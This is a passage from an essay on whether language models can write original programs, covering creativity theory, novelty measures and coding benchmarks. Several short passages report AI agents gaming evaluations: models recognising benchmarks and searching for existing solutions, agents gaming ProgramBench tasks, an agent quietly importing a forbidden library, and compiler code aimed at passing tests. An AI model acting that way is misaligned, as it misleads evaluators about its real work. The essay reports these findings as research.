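In 2018 Eric Holloway and Robert Marks published a proof that no algorithm can detect unlimited novelty. They were writing about open-ended evolution, the attempt to build simulations that produce new things forever. Their proof uses a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which states that for any formal system of mathematics there is a number *L* such that the system can't prove that any particular text has a Kolmogorov complexity greater than *L*.

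The reason is similar to Turing's. Suppose the system could prove that some text has a complexity above a very large *L*. A short program could go through all the proofs in order, stop at the first one of this kind, and print the text. The program would be much shorter than *L* bits, since writing down even a huge number takes few digits. But then the text's complexity would be below *L*, and the proof would be wrong. Finzi and colleagues note that *L* is often no more than a few thousand. If novelty means ever-growing Kolmogorov complexity, an observer who relies on proofs will soon be unable to confirm it.

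Holloway drew a much stronger conclusion in 2020, telling Mind Matters that the result made it "impossible to generate endless novelty through algorithmic techniques". This confuses detecting novelty with producing it. A program that lists every string produces texts of unlimited complexity, whether or not anyone can prove how complex a particular text is.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues acknowledge that this example meets the standard too easily. They propose a stricter one, which uses measures of complexity under which random strings count as simple and requires that complexity not fall much once it has risen. They prove that a system can meet this stricter standard only if some questions about its future are undecidable, and they give an example, first proposed by Chaitin, of a system that meets it. So even under the stricter standard, endless novelty requires unpredictability.

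A program is new relative to a reference set, so deciding whether it is new doesn't require confirming unlimited novelty. If the set is finite, a computer can compare the program line by line with everything in it. But Rice's theorem also rules out a general method for deciding whether two programs always behave alike.

Holloway was more careful about people in a fable for the same website (Holloway, 2018). A king asks whether invention must someday cease, and his adviser replies that the limit applies only to machines. The adviser says that human beings escape it if they are not machines, but "we do not know for a fact" whether they are, a question the theorem doesn't help to settle.

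### The argument from Gödel

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to settle it in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose took up the argument in 1989. They started from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Take any consistent formal system, meaning one that never proves a contradiction, whose rules a computer can apply and which covers basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that is true exactly when the system can't prove it. If the system is consistent, it can't prove the sentence, so the sentence is true. Lucas and Penrose then argue as follows:

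1. A machine that does mathematics is equivalent to some formal system.
2. A consistent system cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
3. A human mathematician can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the human mathematician is not equivalent to any such machine.

Philosophers have mostly attacked step 3. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had given the standard reply in 1960. The mathematician can see that *if* the system is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, but the usual systems can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that the Gödel sentence is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. That may be reasonable for a simple system, but a system that matched everything a human mathematician could prove would be enormously complicated, and nobody could be sure it was consistent. Human mathematicians also make mistakes and contradict themselves,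 and the limit in Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems.

Defenders can say that mathematicians don't just follow a fixed system but also choose new axioms. Gödel himself hoped that this would get round his theorem. In *Forbidden Information*, Levin argues against that hope by proposing that no physical process, deterministic or random, can gain significant information about a mathematical target such as the set of all true statements of arithmetic. That would apply to people choosing axioms as much as to computers. But Levin calls this an unprovable postulate and compares it to the impossibility of drawing power from uniform heat. Someone who thinks the human mind is an exception can reject it without contradicting any theorem.

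Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, machines could still write original programs. Their argument would show that people can recognise some truths that a given machine can't prove, but very little programming depends on such truths. For instance, a computer can settle whether a routine sorts three numbers correctly by trying every possible order.

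## Originality and recombination in programs

No theorem shows that a machine can't write an original program, but critics also complain that machines only recombine what people have already written. In one sense, every program is a recombination, whoever writes it. A Python program is a string of characters from a fixed set, and the processor that runs it has a fixed list of instructions.

So the complaint is vague until the critic says which level of the program it applies to. Suppose a language model writes a program that sorts a long list by cutting it into short pieces, sorting each piece and merging the results. Its characters are all old, and its routines, such as the few lines that swap two numbers, probably are too. The algorithm would be new if nobody had put those steps together before. The concept is the level above the algorithm, here the idea of replacing one big sorting job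 with several small ones. A program can have new ideas but old routines, like Redis, or be new only in its text, like a bubble sort in a newly invented language.

### Boden's distinctions

Many researchers on machine creativity use distinctions drawn by the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Her *Creativity in a Nutshell* calls an idea or artefact creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. GenProg's empty list was surprising but had no value. An idea is P-creative, or psychologically creative, if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative, or historically creative, if nobody has had it before. Her example of P-creativity is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden thinks the girl deserves credit unless someone had given her the parts of the comparison.

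Mergesort splits a list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the two. A student who works it out without having met it is P-creative. John von Neumann, who is usually credited with inventing it in 1945, was H-creative. A language model has almost certainly seen mergesort in training, so it is neither P-creative nor H-creative when it writes one.

Boden also distinguishes three ways of being creative. One of them, combinational creativity, puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Whoever first combined quicksort with insertion sort was being creative in this way. Quicksort picks one number from the list as a pivot, moves smaller numbers to one side and larger ones to the other, and then treats each side in the same way. It is fast on long lists but wastes effort on very short ones. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those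 already sorted, which works well on short lists and badly on long ones. The combined program uses quicksort until the pieces are short, then finishes with insertion sort.

Exploratory creativity stays within a "conceptual space", a style of thinking with its own rules, and finds something there that people had not noticed. Boden compares it to leaving the motorway for a small road that was already on the map. AlphaDev's search was exploratory in this sense, since the rules of its game already allowed the 17-instruction routine it found.

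Transformational creativity changes or drops one of the rules. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, gives the example of the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who had to give up the constraint that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene is a ring.

A similar rule in sorting is that a program can get information about a list only by comparing two numbers at a time. A list of *n* different numbers can be in any of *n*! orders, and in the worst case a comparison eliminates at most half of the remaining orders. Any program that follows the rule therefore needs at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons in the worst case, which is about 18.5 million for a million numbers. But if they are all whole numbers between one and a million, counting sort can sort them in only a few million steps without comparing any two of them. It goes through the list once,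 counting how often each value occurs, and then writes out the values in order, repeating each as many times as it occurred.

Geraint Wiggins, another researcher on computer creativity, objected that transforming a space is just exploring a larger one, the space of possible rules. Boden replied that only transformation changes the initial rules. She also concedes that there is no clear line between the two, because even a trivial rule change makes something possible that was impossible before. DeepMind's AlphaDev searched for sorting routines using only some of the processor's instructions, and Neri was free to use the rest. Taken literally, Boden's definition implies that he transformed AlphaDev's space, though most people would say that he explored a slightly larger one.

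### Human invention as recombination

People also invent by recombining. The economist Joseph Schumpeter described innovation as carrying out new combinations, and he cited Jean-Baptiste Say as a precursor of this idea.

In *The Act of Creation* (1964), Koestler calls Charles Darwin perhaps the outstanding illustration of originality through recombination. "With a pinch of salt", Koestler says, Darwin's essential achievement was to combine the ideas of two Greek philosophers. Anaximander had taught that humans descend from an aquatic animal, and Empedocles that the fittest survive among random assemblies of organic forms. Darwin wrote "I pretend to no originality of idea" in a disclaimer that he drafted for *On the Origin of Species* but left out, and claimed merit only for the line of proof and for reducing facts to law.

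In *Where Darwin doesn't fit* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur extends the argument to all technology. Satellite navigation, for instance, combines satellites, atomic clocks, radio equipment and computer chips. Some inventions exploit a newly discovered effect, as radar exploits the reflection of radio waves from metal, but Arthur points out that people need existing technologies to do this.

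Arthur and Wolfgang Polak tested the idea on a computer. They started with one component, a NAND gate (a circuit whose output is off only when both its inputs are on). The computer wired copies together at random. They had given it a list of useful functions, and any circuit that performed one of them became a component for later rounds. After about a quarter of a million steps, the computer had built an 8-bit adder, the basis of a simple calculator. When they took the simpler functions off the list, the complex circuits never appeared.

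These cases support a short argument:

1. Some original human inventions are combinations of things that already existed.
2. If a combination of existing things can be original when a person makes it, the fact that something is such a combination does not show that it is unoriginal when a machine makes it.
3. So "it only recombines" is not enough to show that a machine's program is unoriginal.

The first premise is only that some invention is recombination. Boden agrees, since she counts Shakespeare's image of sleep as both combinational and H-creative. The usual reply is that some inventions, such as Kekulé's ring, change the space of possibilities. That is a good reply to the claim that all invention is recombination, but it doesn't contradict the premise.

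A critic can still make a narrower claim, that people transform spaces while machines only combine and explore. The experiment with NAND gates doesn't refute this, because every digital logic circuit can be built from NAND gates, so the adder was among the possibilities from the start. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises such models for searching a fixed set of possibilities and for combining artifacts, whereas inventors combine ideas.

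Boden's best candidates for transformation by machine are programs that randomly change their own rules. Karl Sims's system evolves programs that draw images. A change could nest one whole program inside another, and the offspring often looked nothing like its parents. The sculptor William Latham allowed only small changes, such as a different parameter value, and his images kept a recognisable style. In both systems a person chose which images to breed from.

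Even if the narrower claim were true, it would not separate machines from most programmers. Boden thinks the vast majority of what creative scientists and artists do is exploration. A transformation can also be a combination. Counting sort consists of a loop and a row of counters, neither of which was new, but the way it used them broke the rule about comparisons.

### When two programs are the same algorithm

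Showing that an algorithm is new requires a way to tell whether two programs use the same algorithm. The logician Richard Shore asked for an exact definition that would group programs by algorithm. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no such definition exists.

Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The modern version divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder, and repeats. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller from the larger until the two are equal. For 1,000 and 3, the first takes two divisions and the second takes 335 subtractions, yet people call both the Euclidean algorithm. On a very simple machine that writes the number five as five strokes, the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, so the two versions become the same program.

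Whether they count as the same depends on the purpose. An engineer with a slow processor cares about the 335 steps, while a mathematician who wants to extend the method to polynomials cares about the idea behind it. The answer can also depend on whom one asks. Blass and colleagues remark that if one person invents an algorithm and another modifies it, the inventor is more likely to say that the two are the same.

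Even one person with one purpose can have trouble deciding whether two algorithms are the same. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into stacks of about three to six, sorting each stack by insertion sort, and merging the stacks in pairs. He chooses the stack size for convenience, so changing it from four papers to five hardly makes a new algorithm. But with stacks of one paper the method is mergesort, and with a single stack of all the papers it is insertion sort. If no small change makes a new algorithm, then mergesort and insertion sort are the same algorithm, which almost nobody believes.

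Others have proposed definitions anyway. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) treats an algorithm as a set of execution traces, records of the steps a program takes. This definition would presumably count the two versions of Euclid's method as different algorithms, since their traces differ.

Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, defines a distance between programs instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. It uses rules that turn any program into one with the same behaviour, such as a rule for renaming variables. The size of a rule is the length of the shortest program that carries it out, and the size of a chain of rules is that of its largest rule. The distance between two programs is the size of the smallest chain from one to the other. A short program can rename variables, so programs that differ only in their variable names are close together.

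Copying one program into another as a comment does not make every distance small. One could copy mergesort into a quicksort program as an inactive comment, one character at a time, and then switch over to the comment. Each addition is a small step, but a general rule for switching is not allowed, because it would change the behaviour of any program whose comment did something else. A rule that switches only when it is safe has to contain information about the particular programs, which makes it a large step.

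Nobody can calculate this distance in general. Doubrovinski proves that for programs that give an answer on infinitely many inputs, no procedure can estimate it even roughly, including a procedure that is given answers to the halting problem.

### What current measures compare

Practical measures of originality are more limited, and the simplest compare text. One method lists every run of four characters in each program, then divides the number of runs the programs share by the number of distinct runs across both. The lines `swap(a,b)` and `swap(x,y)` each contain six such runs. They share two of the ten distinct runs, which gives an overlap of 0.2 and a distance of 0.8, even though they differ only in their variable names.

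Comparing only what programs return has the opposite fault. In *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity*, Sohail and Ali (2025) describe two programs that both return 181. One searches through millions of pairs of numbers for the largest solution of the equation 2ⁿ − 7 = *x*², and the other just contains the number 181.

Their own measure, called EMOC, describes a program by four kinds of feature:

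- Evaluation records whether the program's outputs ever disagree with those of the program it is compared with.
- Memory records how its memory use grows as the input gets longer.
- Operations records which basic operations it uses, such as additions and multiplications.
- Complexity records how its running time grows as the input gets longer.

The growth figures are ratios of running times at successive input sizes. When a list doubles from 1,000 numbers to 2,000, bubble sort takes about four times as long and mergesort about 2.2 times as long, regardless of variable names or computer speed.

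Sohail and Ali collected 350 Python programs for sorting, searching a list and testing for prime numbers. They gave a standard clustering method the features of the sorting programs and the number of different algorithms, but not which algorithm each program used. The clusters matched the programmers' own labels with 79.1 percent accuracy. This is good evidence that the features carry information about the algorithm, but the method misplaces about one program in five, so it can't settle whether a program is original.

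They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for sorting programs while raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model more likely to choose less probable tokens. All the programs that ran also sorted correctly. At higher temperatures, the programs used more kinds of operation, but their algorithms did not vary much. With the temperature fixed, larger models produced more varied programs than smaller ones. This experiment measured how much a model's programs differ from one another, so a model could score well by reproducing the sorting methods found in textbooks.

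*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests two of Boden's types of creativity, combinational and exploratory. For the 1,308 combinational problems, a language model merged code from different fields into one working program and then wrote the problem that this program solves. The 551 exploratory problems start from a solved task and ban a technique that the solution used. For example, one task is to find how many hamburgers a cook can make from given ingredients and a budget. It must be solved without binary search, the usual method, which guesses a number, checks whether the cook can afford that many, and halves the range each time.

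An answer that fails the tests scores zero. One that passes scores its novelty, which is its distance from a comparison program:

novelty = (1 − cos) + (1 − overlap).

The overlap is the share of four-character runs described above. For the other term, a neural network converts each program into a list of numbers. Similar programs should get similar lists, and cos is 1 when the two lists are proportional. The program is compared with the programs that went into the mixture in the combinational problems, and with an answer to the same task without the ban in the exploratory ones.

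Wang and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, solved fewer than 60 percent of the problems of either type at the first attempt. In one family of models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models solved more problems, but their answers were no more novel and sometimes less so. Greater size helped much more with combination than with exploration. Boden had expected combination to be the hardest type for computers, because telling an interesting combination from a pointless one takes a rich store of knowledge, which language models have since acquired. Reasoning at length before answering helped models with problems that banned techniques, but hardly at all with combination problems.

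The scores correlated fairly well with experts' rankings (0.78). Wang and colleagues also checked that superficial edits barely affect the neural network's part of the score. Renaming one variable moved a program by 0.0008, compared with an average distance of 0.081 between different models' answers to the same problem. But lengthening the comments from 184 to 801 characters in total moved it by 0.033, about two-fifths of that average, without changing what the program did.

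The choice of comparison is a deeper problem. A model that uses binary search by default, and another textbook method when binary search is forbidden, has not had an idea that is new even to itself, although Wang and colleagues say that their score is closer to P-creativity than to H-creativity.

### A renamed, a translated and a new sorting program

A good measure of algorithmic novelty would give a low score to a known Python quicksort with every variable renamed, or to the same quicksort translated into C, and a high score to a program that uses a newly invented sorting method.

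| Measure | Renamed quicksort | Translated quicksort | New sorting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Looks partly new | Looks almost entirely new | Looks new, as would an old method in different words |
| EMOC | Looks the same | Growth ratios should match, but the counts of operations may not | Looks new only if its growth or its operations are unusual |
| CreativeBench | Nearly the same to the neural network, partly new by text | Untested, since all the problems are in Python | Scores high, as would any old method that differs enough from the comparison |

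EMOC does best on the renamed program, but it would probably group a new method with the mergesorts if the method used the same operations and its running time grew at the same rate. None of the measures would show that the third person's method is historically new. To establish that, someone still has to search the literature and judge whether any algorithm they find is the same.

### Degrees of originality

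Copyright and patent law set different standards for originality. Copyright protects a program's text and requires that its author created it independently, so two programmers who happen to write the same code without copying can each hold a copyright. To be patented, an invention must be new compared with everything already public, so independently reinventing something isn't enough. The invention must also not be "obvious to a person skilled in the art". According to Boden, an AI program's design for a three-dimensional chip had passed this test by the early 1980s. Roughly, copyright requires P-creativity, while a patent requires H-creativity and non-obviousness. Neri thought that someone had very likely written his C++ routine before, so he could not have expected to patent it.

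Boden recommends asking how creative an idea is, and in which ways, instead of whether it is creative at all. For a program that works, this comes down to six questions:

- What does it differ from? Differing from the model's usual output is the weakest claim, differing from its training data is stronger, and differing from everything published is stronger still.
- Is the difference in the text, the routines, the algorithm or the concept?
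- How separate were the things it combines? Koestler took the "previous independence of the components" as a measure of achievement, in a passage that The Marginalian's *How Creativity in Humor, Art, and Science Works* (2013) reproduces.
- Does it break a rule that earlier programs kept, as counting sort did?
- Would a skilled programmer have found it obvious? If capable people had looked for it and failed, it probably wasn't.
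- How much of the method did people supply?

AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers differed from the human benchmark by one instruction and broke no rules. But people had been writing sorting routines for decades, and nobody had given AlphaDev any part of the method.

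## Whether language models recall programs or construct them

AlphaDev had no human sorting routine to copy, but a language model has learned from an enormous amount of code. Any sorting program it writes could be a copy, a known algorithm written out afresh, or a solution worked out from the request. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, call these reciting, retrieving and synthesizing. A lot of ordinary programming is retrieving, as when a programmer writes out the mergesort algorithm they learned at university.

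Models do recite some code. Maveli and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 3.6 to 20.8 percent of the reference solutions in common coding tests appear almost word for word in large public training collections. OpenAI stopped using a standard bug-fixing test partly because its problems had leaked into models' training data (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). It is harder to tell how a model produced a program that matches no known text.

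### Familiar algorithms in unfamiliar forms

Maveli and colleagues asked 15 models to write 77 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network, in seven programming languages. The prompt named the algorithm and included a test input, and a program passed if it printed exactly the right output. The models passed 45.5 percent of the 599 problems on average. The paper's own figure of 41.2 percent leaves out two closed models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B passed 88 percent, while the larger CodeLlama-34B passed 12.9 percent. Most of these models were small or old, so the pass rates are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

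The more interesting result concerns the form of the input. A road map can reach a program in several ways:

- An edge list gives the roads one by one.
- An adjacency list gives each town's neighbours.
- An adjacency matrix is a grid with a row and a column for every town.
- An incidence matrix has a row for every town and a column for every road.

All four formats contain the same information, and a few lines of code can convert one into another. Yet models' success rate was more than ten percentage points lower with an adjacency matrix than with an edge list, even on the same algorithm. This suggests that they had learned the algorithm together with its usual input format, since someone who understood the algorithm could convert the matrix into a list first. But only 10 of the 24 graph problems had a matrix version, so the comparison covers few algorithms, and people also make more mistakes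 with formats they rarely use.

If a model fails because it recalls an algorithm only partly, showing it a working program should help a lot. Maveli and colleagues added a working program to the prompt whenever they could find one on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On the 219 problems that the models usually failed, the pass rate rose only from 12.9 to 16.9 percent. Across all the problems, it did not rise. These models evidently had trouble both recalling a known algorithm and adapting it.

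Among 2,625 pairs of programs by different models, no pair was identical, and the average text similarity was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a related comparison covering 37 algorithms, about 80 percent of the pairs used the same underlying approach. Maveli and colleagues read this as a sign of retrieval, because the models tended to use the same method but word it differently. This is weak evidence, because the prompt had already named the algorithm. Two students who worked it out independently from that name and a description would also use the same approach.

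### Comparing output with the training data

A more direct way to look for copying is to compare a model's output with everything it learned from. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) did this for SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models whose training data is public. For each passage a model wrote, they searched the data for the passages closest in meaning. They then divided that similarity by the typical similarity for human writing that was not in the data. A score of 1 means that the model's text is about as close to its training data as that human writing is.

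SmolLM scored about 1 when it continued a document that a person had begun, and SmolLM2 scored slightly higher. Both stayed closer to the training data when they had no document to continue. Training the models to follow instructions made their correct answers more novel. The larger version of SmolLM2 was less novel than the smaller one. Correct answers to school mathematics problems stayed relatively close to the training data, which Davydov and colleagues attribute to the small number of ways to write a correct solution. The tests did not include code, but correct short programs probably stay close to the training data for the same reason.

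One of their examples shows that an error can be scored as novel. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, one model answered that it is not harmful. That answer scored 4.88, which means it was very close to something in the training data. The version trained to follow instructions warned of a blockage in the digestive system, and its answer scored 0.51, which counts as novel. Davydov and colleagues count both answers as correct, but the reference answer was that gum passes through the digestive system. With code, researchers can run the program to see whether it works.

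### A preference for popular methods

If models mostly retrieve, they should favour the methods that appear most often in human code. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) tested this on 1,000 programming contest problems with many correct human solutions. They had 24 models write 50 programs for each problem and compared the correct ones with the human solutions using the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of different methods in a set. Fifty programs split evenly between two unrelated methods would score 2, while a 49-to-1 split would score only about 1.1.

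The human solutions scored 14.27 on average. The most varied model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84, about a third as much. Where people had two main ways of solving a problem, the models tended to use the more popular one (a correlation of about 0.7). Pooling programs from all 24 models raised the score only to 6.69, so the models seem to solve problems in many of the same ways.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the human solutions came from many people, and one programmer who had to solve the same problem 50 times would probably repeat herself too. Jangra and Muresan also started with a median of 185 human programs per problem and filtered them for variety, which may have raised the human score.

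The models could also use more methods than they did by default. When the researchers repeatedly asked Google's Gemma 4 31B for a solution unlike its previous ones, it reached 70.5 percent of the human score at equal sample sizes. Naming a less usual type of method worked less well, raising the share of programs that used it from 15.4 to 34.7 percent. When the researchers named the model's usual type, 93.8 percent of programs used it.

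So a model's first answer usually takes the common approach. Retrieval would explain this, but construction could too, because a person who works out a solution from scratch is also likely to find the obvious one first.

### Rebuilding whole programs

Contest problems are short, and a model's training data could include close variants of any of them. ProgramBench, which Yang and colleagues published in May 2026, requires an agent to rebuild an entire program that it can run but not read. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg and the database SQLite, and the median one has 8,635 lines of code. The agent had up to six hours and 1,000 steps. Nearly 249,000 hidden tests then compared the behaviour of the rebuilt programs with that of the originals.

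None of the nine models completely rebuilt any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 percent of the tests on six programs (3 percent). The models had very likely seen the source code in training, so one that could recite whole projects should have done much better. *ProgramBench Vetted*, Vetto's revised set of 50 such tasks, argues that having seen a program in training does not mean a model can recover the code from the program's behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", where a model that has learned that A is B may fail when asked what B is.

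Yang and colleagues also had the models write the programs in a different programming language from the original. Reciting the original would then be useless, so scores should fall if the models depended on recitation. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but all three of OpenAI's GPT models improved by 4.2 percent, and the others stayed about the same. One reason may be that more of the programs were now in Python, which may have suited some models better.

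This is good evidence against recitation, at least for most of the models, but it has two weaknesses. The models had already chosen a different language in half of the ordinary runs, so the rule changed less than it seems to. A model could also remember how the original works and translate it, which would be a form of retrieval that the language rule can't detect.

The rebuilt programs were also structured differently from the originals, which is evidence against recitation. Among those that passed at least three quarters of their tests, the median length was 1,173 lines and the median number of files was 3, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. The models put most of the code in one or a few files and wrote far fewer functions, which human programmers would not necessarily consider good design.

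The scores were out of date within a week, when Lieret (2026), one of ProgramBench's creators, announced that GPT-5.5 had completely solved a first task. It did so at two settings of reasoning effort, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. Two complete solutions in different languages are hard to explain as recitation of a single text.

Higher scores do not always mean better programming, though. Snorkel (2026), a company that runs another coding test, found that 49 percent of Claude Fable 5's attempts, and 16.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, showed signs that the model had recognised the task as a benchmark. Attempts with such signs often included a search for an existing solution. Snorkel also says the ProgramBench team reported that agents gamed its tasks even with the internet blocked. One therefore has to read the record of how an agent rebuilt a program before taking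 the result as evidence of construction.

### Chess engines in languages that had none

Another way to rule out recitation is to request a program that nobody has written in the chosen language. Acher and Jézéquel (2026) did this with chess engines (programs that play chess) in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* Acher had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write 34 engines in 17 languages. For the 29 in the main study, he could report errors or ask for stronger play, but he did not name any algorithm or chess technique.

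The agents wrote at least one working engine in every language. Acher and Jézéquel searched for earlier open-source engines of comparable scope and found none in several of the languages, including TeX, which people use for typesetting, and Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with eight instructions. A Brainfuck program can't directly look up a chosen square of the board, so one agent wrote a Python program that generates the Brainfuck code. Each lookup becomes a choice among 64 cases and takes up about 20 kilobytes. The resulting engine is 5.6 megabytes long, looks only three half-moves ahead and plays badly, but the agent apparently had no comparable Brainfuck engine to copy.

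Good chess engines already existed in languages such as C and Java, so the agents could have copied them. Acher and Jézéquel checked each engine for borrowed libraries, distinctive constants from famous engines, and remarks by the agent about adapting someone else's code. They judged that the agents had written 27 of the 29 from scratch. One of the other two used a published library for the rules of chess. The other was supposed to be written in CSS, a language for styling web pages, but the agent had quietly imported a Python chess library in early drafts.

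They then compared one component, quiescence search, in 26 engines. An engine that stops calculating halfway through an exchange of pieces will misjudge the position, so this component continues until no important captures are left. All 26 versions followed the same five steps, and 19 used the term "stand pat" from the Chess Programming Wiki, a reference site for engine developers. The wording was otherwise quite different. Versions in different languages typically shared 15 to 30 percent of their vocabulary, and the closest pair, at 47 percent, was a Java engine and its direct translation into Rust.

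Acher and Jézéquel conclude that the agents had absorbed a common description of how chess engines work and wrote their own code from it. The shared terminology supports this. They give more weight to a constant between 900 and 950, which 11 versions used to skip captures that could not rescue a bad position. They say independent work would not have reproduced the wiki's number so precisely. But the constant represents the value of a queen, which players have long put at about nine pawns, or 900 in the units engines use, so a programmer who had never read the wiki could easily have picked it.

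Either way, the agents retrieved the algorithm and constructed much of the program. The Brainfuck engine chooses its moves by a method that has been standard for decades, but almost all of its code is new. Critics who say that models only recall can therefore cite the engine's algorithm, while supporters who say that models build new software can cite its code.

### Anthropic's C compiler

People had the same disagreement over a much larger program. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 copies of Claude had written a compiler for the language C. The copies had no internet access and worked for nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost about $20,000. The compiler was about 100,000 lines of Rust and could compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

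The compiler relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and it produced slower machine code than GCC does with all its optimizations switched off. Carlini didn't write the compiler himself, but he gave the agents a great deal of help. He built the tests and the system that divided up the work. When all the agents got stuck on the same bug in the kernel, he had GCC compile most of the files so that each agent could look for errors in a different part.

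Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code. He considered it a competent textbook design, similar to existing compilers, with nothing new in it. He thought the agents were good at combining known techniques, but that some of the code seemed aimed at passing the tests rather than solving the general problem.

Lattner's criticism is fair, but it concerns the algorithm and the concept, and doesn't show that the agents recited the compiler. Good students would also produce a textbook design, and a teacher would give them credit for making 100,000 lines work together, even though they hadn't invented anything about compilers. Carlini had asked for a C compiler, and the textbook design is a sensible way to write one, so the agents had little reason to look for a new idea.

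### Solutions that beat every recorded one

A model can't have copied a program from a collection if its own program is better than everything in the collection. TIS-100 is a puzzle game in which players program a grid of 12 tiny processors, each with two registers and room for 15 lines of code. Players have spent a decade competing on a public leaderboard to use as few steps, processors and instructions as possible. Reducing one often increases another, so each puzzle has a set of best trade-offs.

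Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) gave 16 language models the programming game TIS-100 and its manual, but not the leaderboard. Each model had one attempt of 10 to 45 minutes at each of 55 puzzles. The models found 133 new best trade-offs on 18 of the puzzles, including three outright speed records. The leaderboard is public, so parts of it may have been in the models' training data, but it did not contain these solutions.

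The models may still have recalled the tricks that the solutions used, since players discuss such tricks online, but they did more than retrieve finished programs. Most of the records lasted only days, because players took up the models' programs and improved on them.

### Whether reward training adds abilities

Training a model only to predict text tends to keep its output close to human code. Reward training might move it further from human code, but researchers disagree about whether such training gives the model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

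Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, giving each model many attempts at every problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then solved more of the problems when given dozens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made good solutions more frequent but added none that the original model couldn't already produce, and that the trained models could no longer find some of the solutions the original could.

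An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems in 2 percent of its attempts. It will solve about two of them with one attempt per problem and about 99 with 256 attempts, because the chance of failing every time is 0.98^256, or about 0.6 percent. Suppose that after training it solves 60 of the problems in 90 percent of its attempts and never solves the other 40. It will now solve about 54 with one attempt per problem, but only 60 with 256.

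The method has a weakness that grows with the number of attempts. Given enough attempts, a trivial program that lists every string would solve every programming problem. If training raises a model's success rate from one in a thousand attempts to one in two, it seems odd to say that the model has gained nothing. Some successes over many attempts are also luck, though this matters more for mathematics problems with short answers than for programs that have to pass many tests.

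The stronger replies to Yue and colleagues describe problems that the original model could not solve. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model by reward for much longer than usual. The trained model solved some tasks that the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Yiyou Sun and colleagues invented families of programming problems that the original model never solved. During training, the model earned almost no reward at first, then its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly perfect. It often needed partial credit to get started, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from if only complete success is rewarded.

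Sun and colleagues also tested how far the new skill extended, using categories much like Boden's. The trained models did well on harder problems of the same kind and on new combinations of skills they had learned, but badly on problems that needed a fundamentally different approach.

A third reply directly concerns recombination. Lifan Yuan and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), taught a model a set of text-altering functions with meaningless names. They then rewarded it for correctly predicting the result of applying one function to the output of another. The model also got better at longer chains, which it had not practised. Training it on correct worked examples of the same two-step problems did not have this effect. The new ability was combining functions, which is a modest kind of novelty but useful to a programmer.

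More recent studies of ordinary code have not settled the matter. Maveli and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20B with reinforcement learning and tested it on 22 algorithms held out of that training. Its pass rate rose from 90.1 to 92.1 percent. Training it instead on its own correct programs raised the rate to 94.1 percent. These differences are too small to mean much. When they repeated the second kind of training with three other random choices of algorithms, the average gain was 0.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.7. The model also started so close to a perfect score that it had little room to show a new ability.

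Jangra and Muresan cite evidence that rewarding only correctness often makes a model repeat the same few solutions. This fits the losses Yue and colleagues found, and it could explain some of the lack of variety in contest programs, although *DivAlgo* did not test this explanation.

So reward training does sometimes seem to add an ability, since models could solve some problems only after it. It is still plausible that a lot of ordinary reward training mainly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Which happens seems to depend on how hard the problems are, how long the training lasts and whether the model gets credit for partial success.

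### What would separate recall from construction

Maveli and colleagues name two kinds of evidence that could distinguish a retrieved program from a constructed one. The first is a record of which training examples caused the model to write the program. A search of the training data, like the one Davydov and colleagues made, can find a similar text but can't show that the model used it. Most companies also don't publish their training data.

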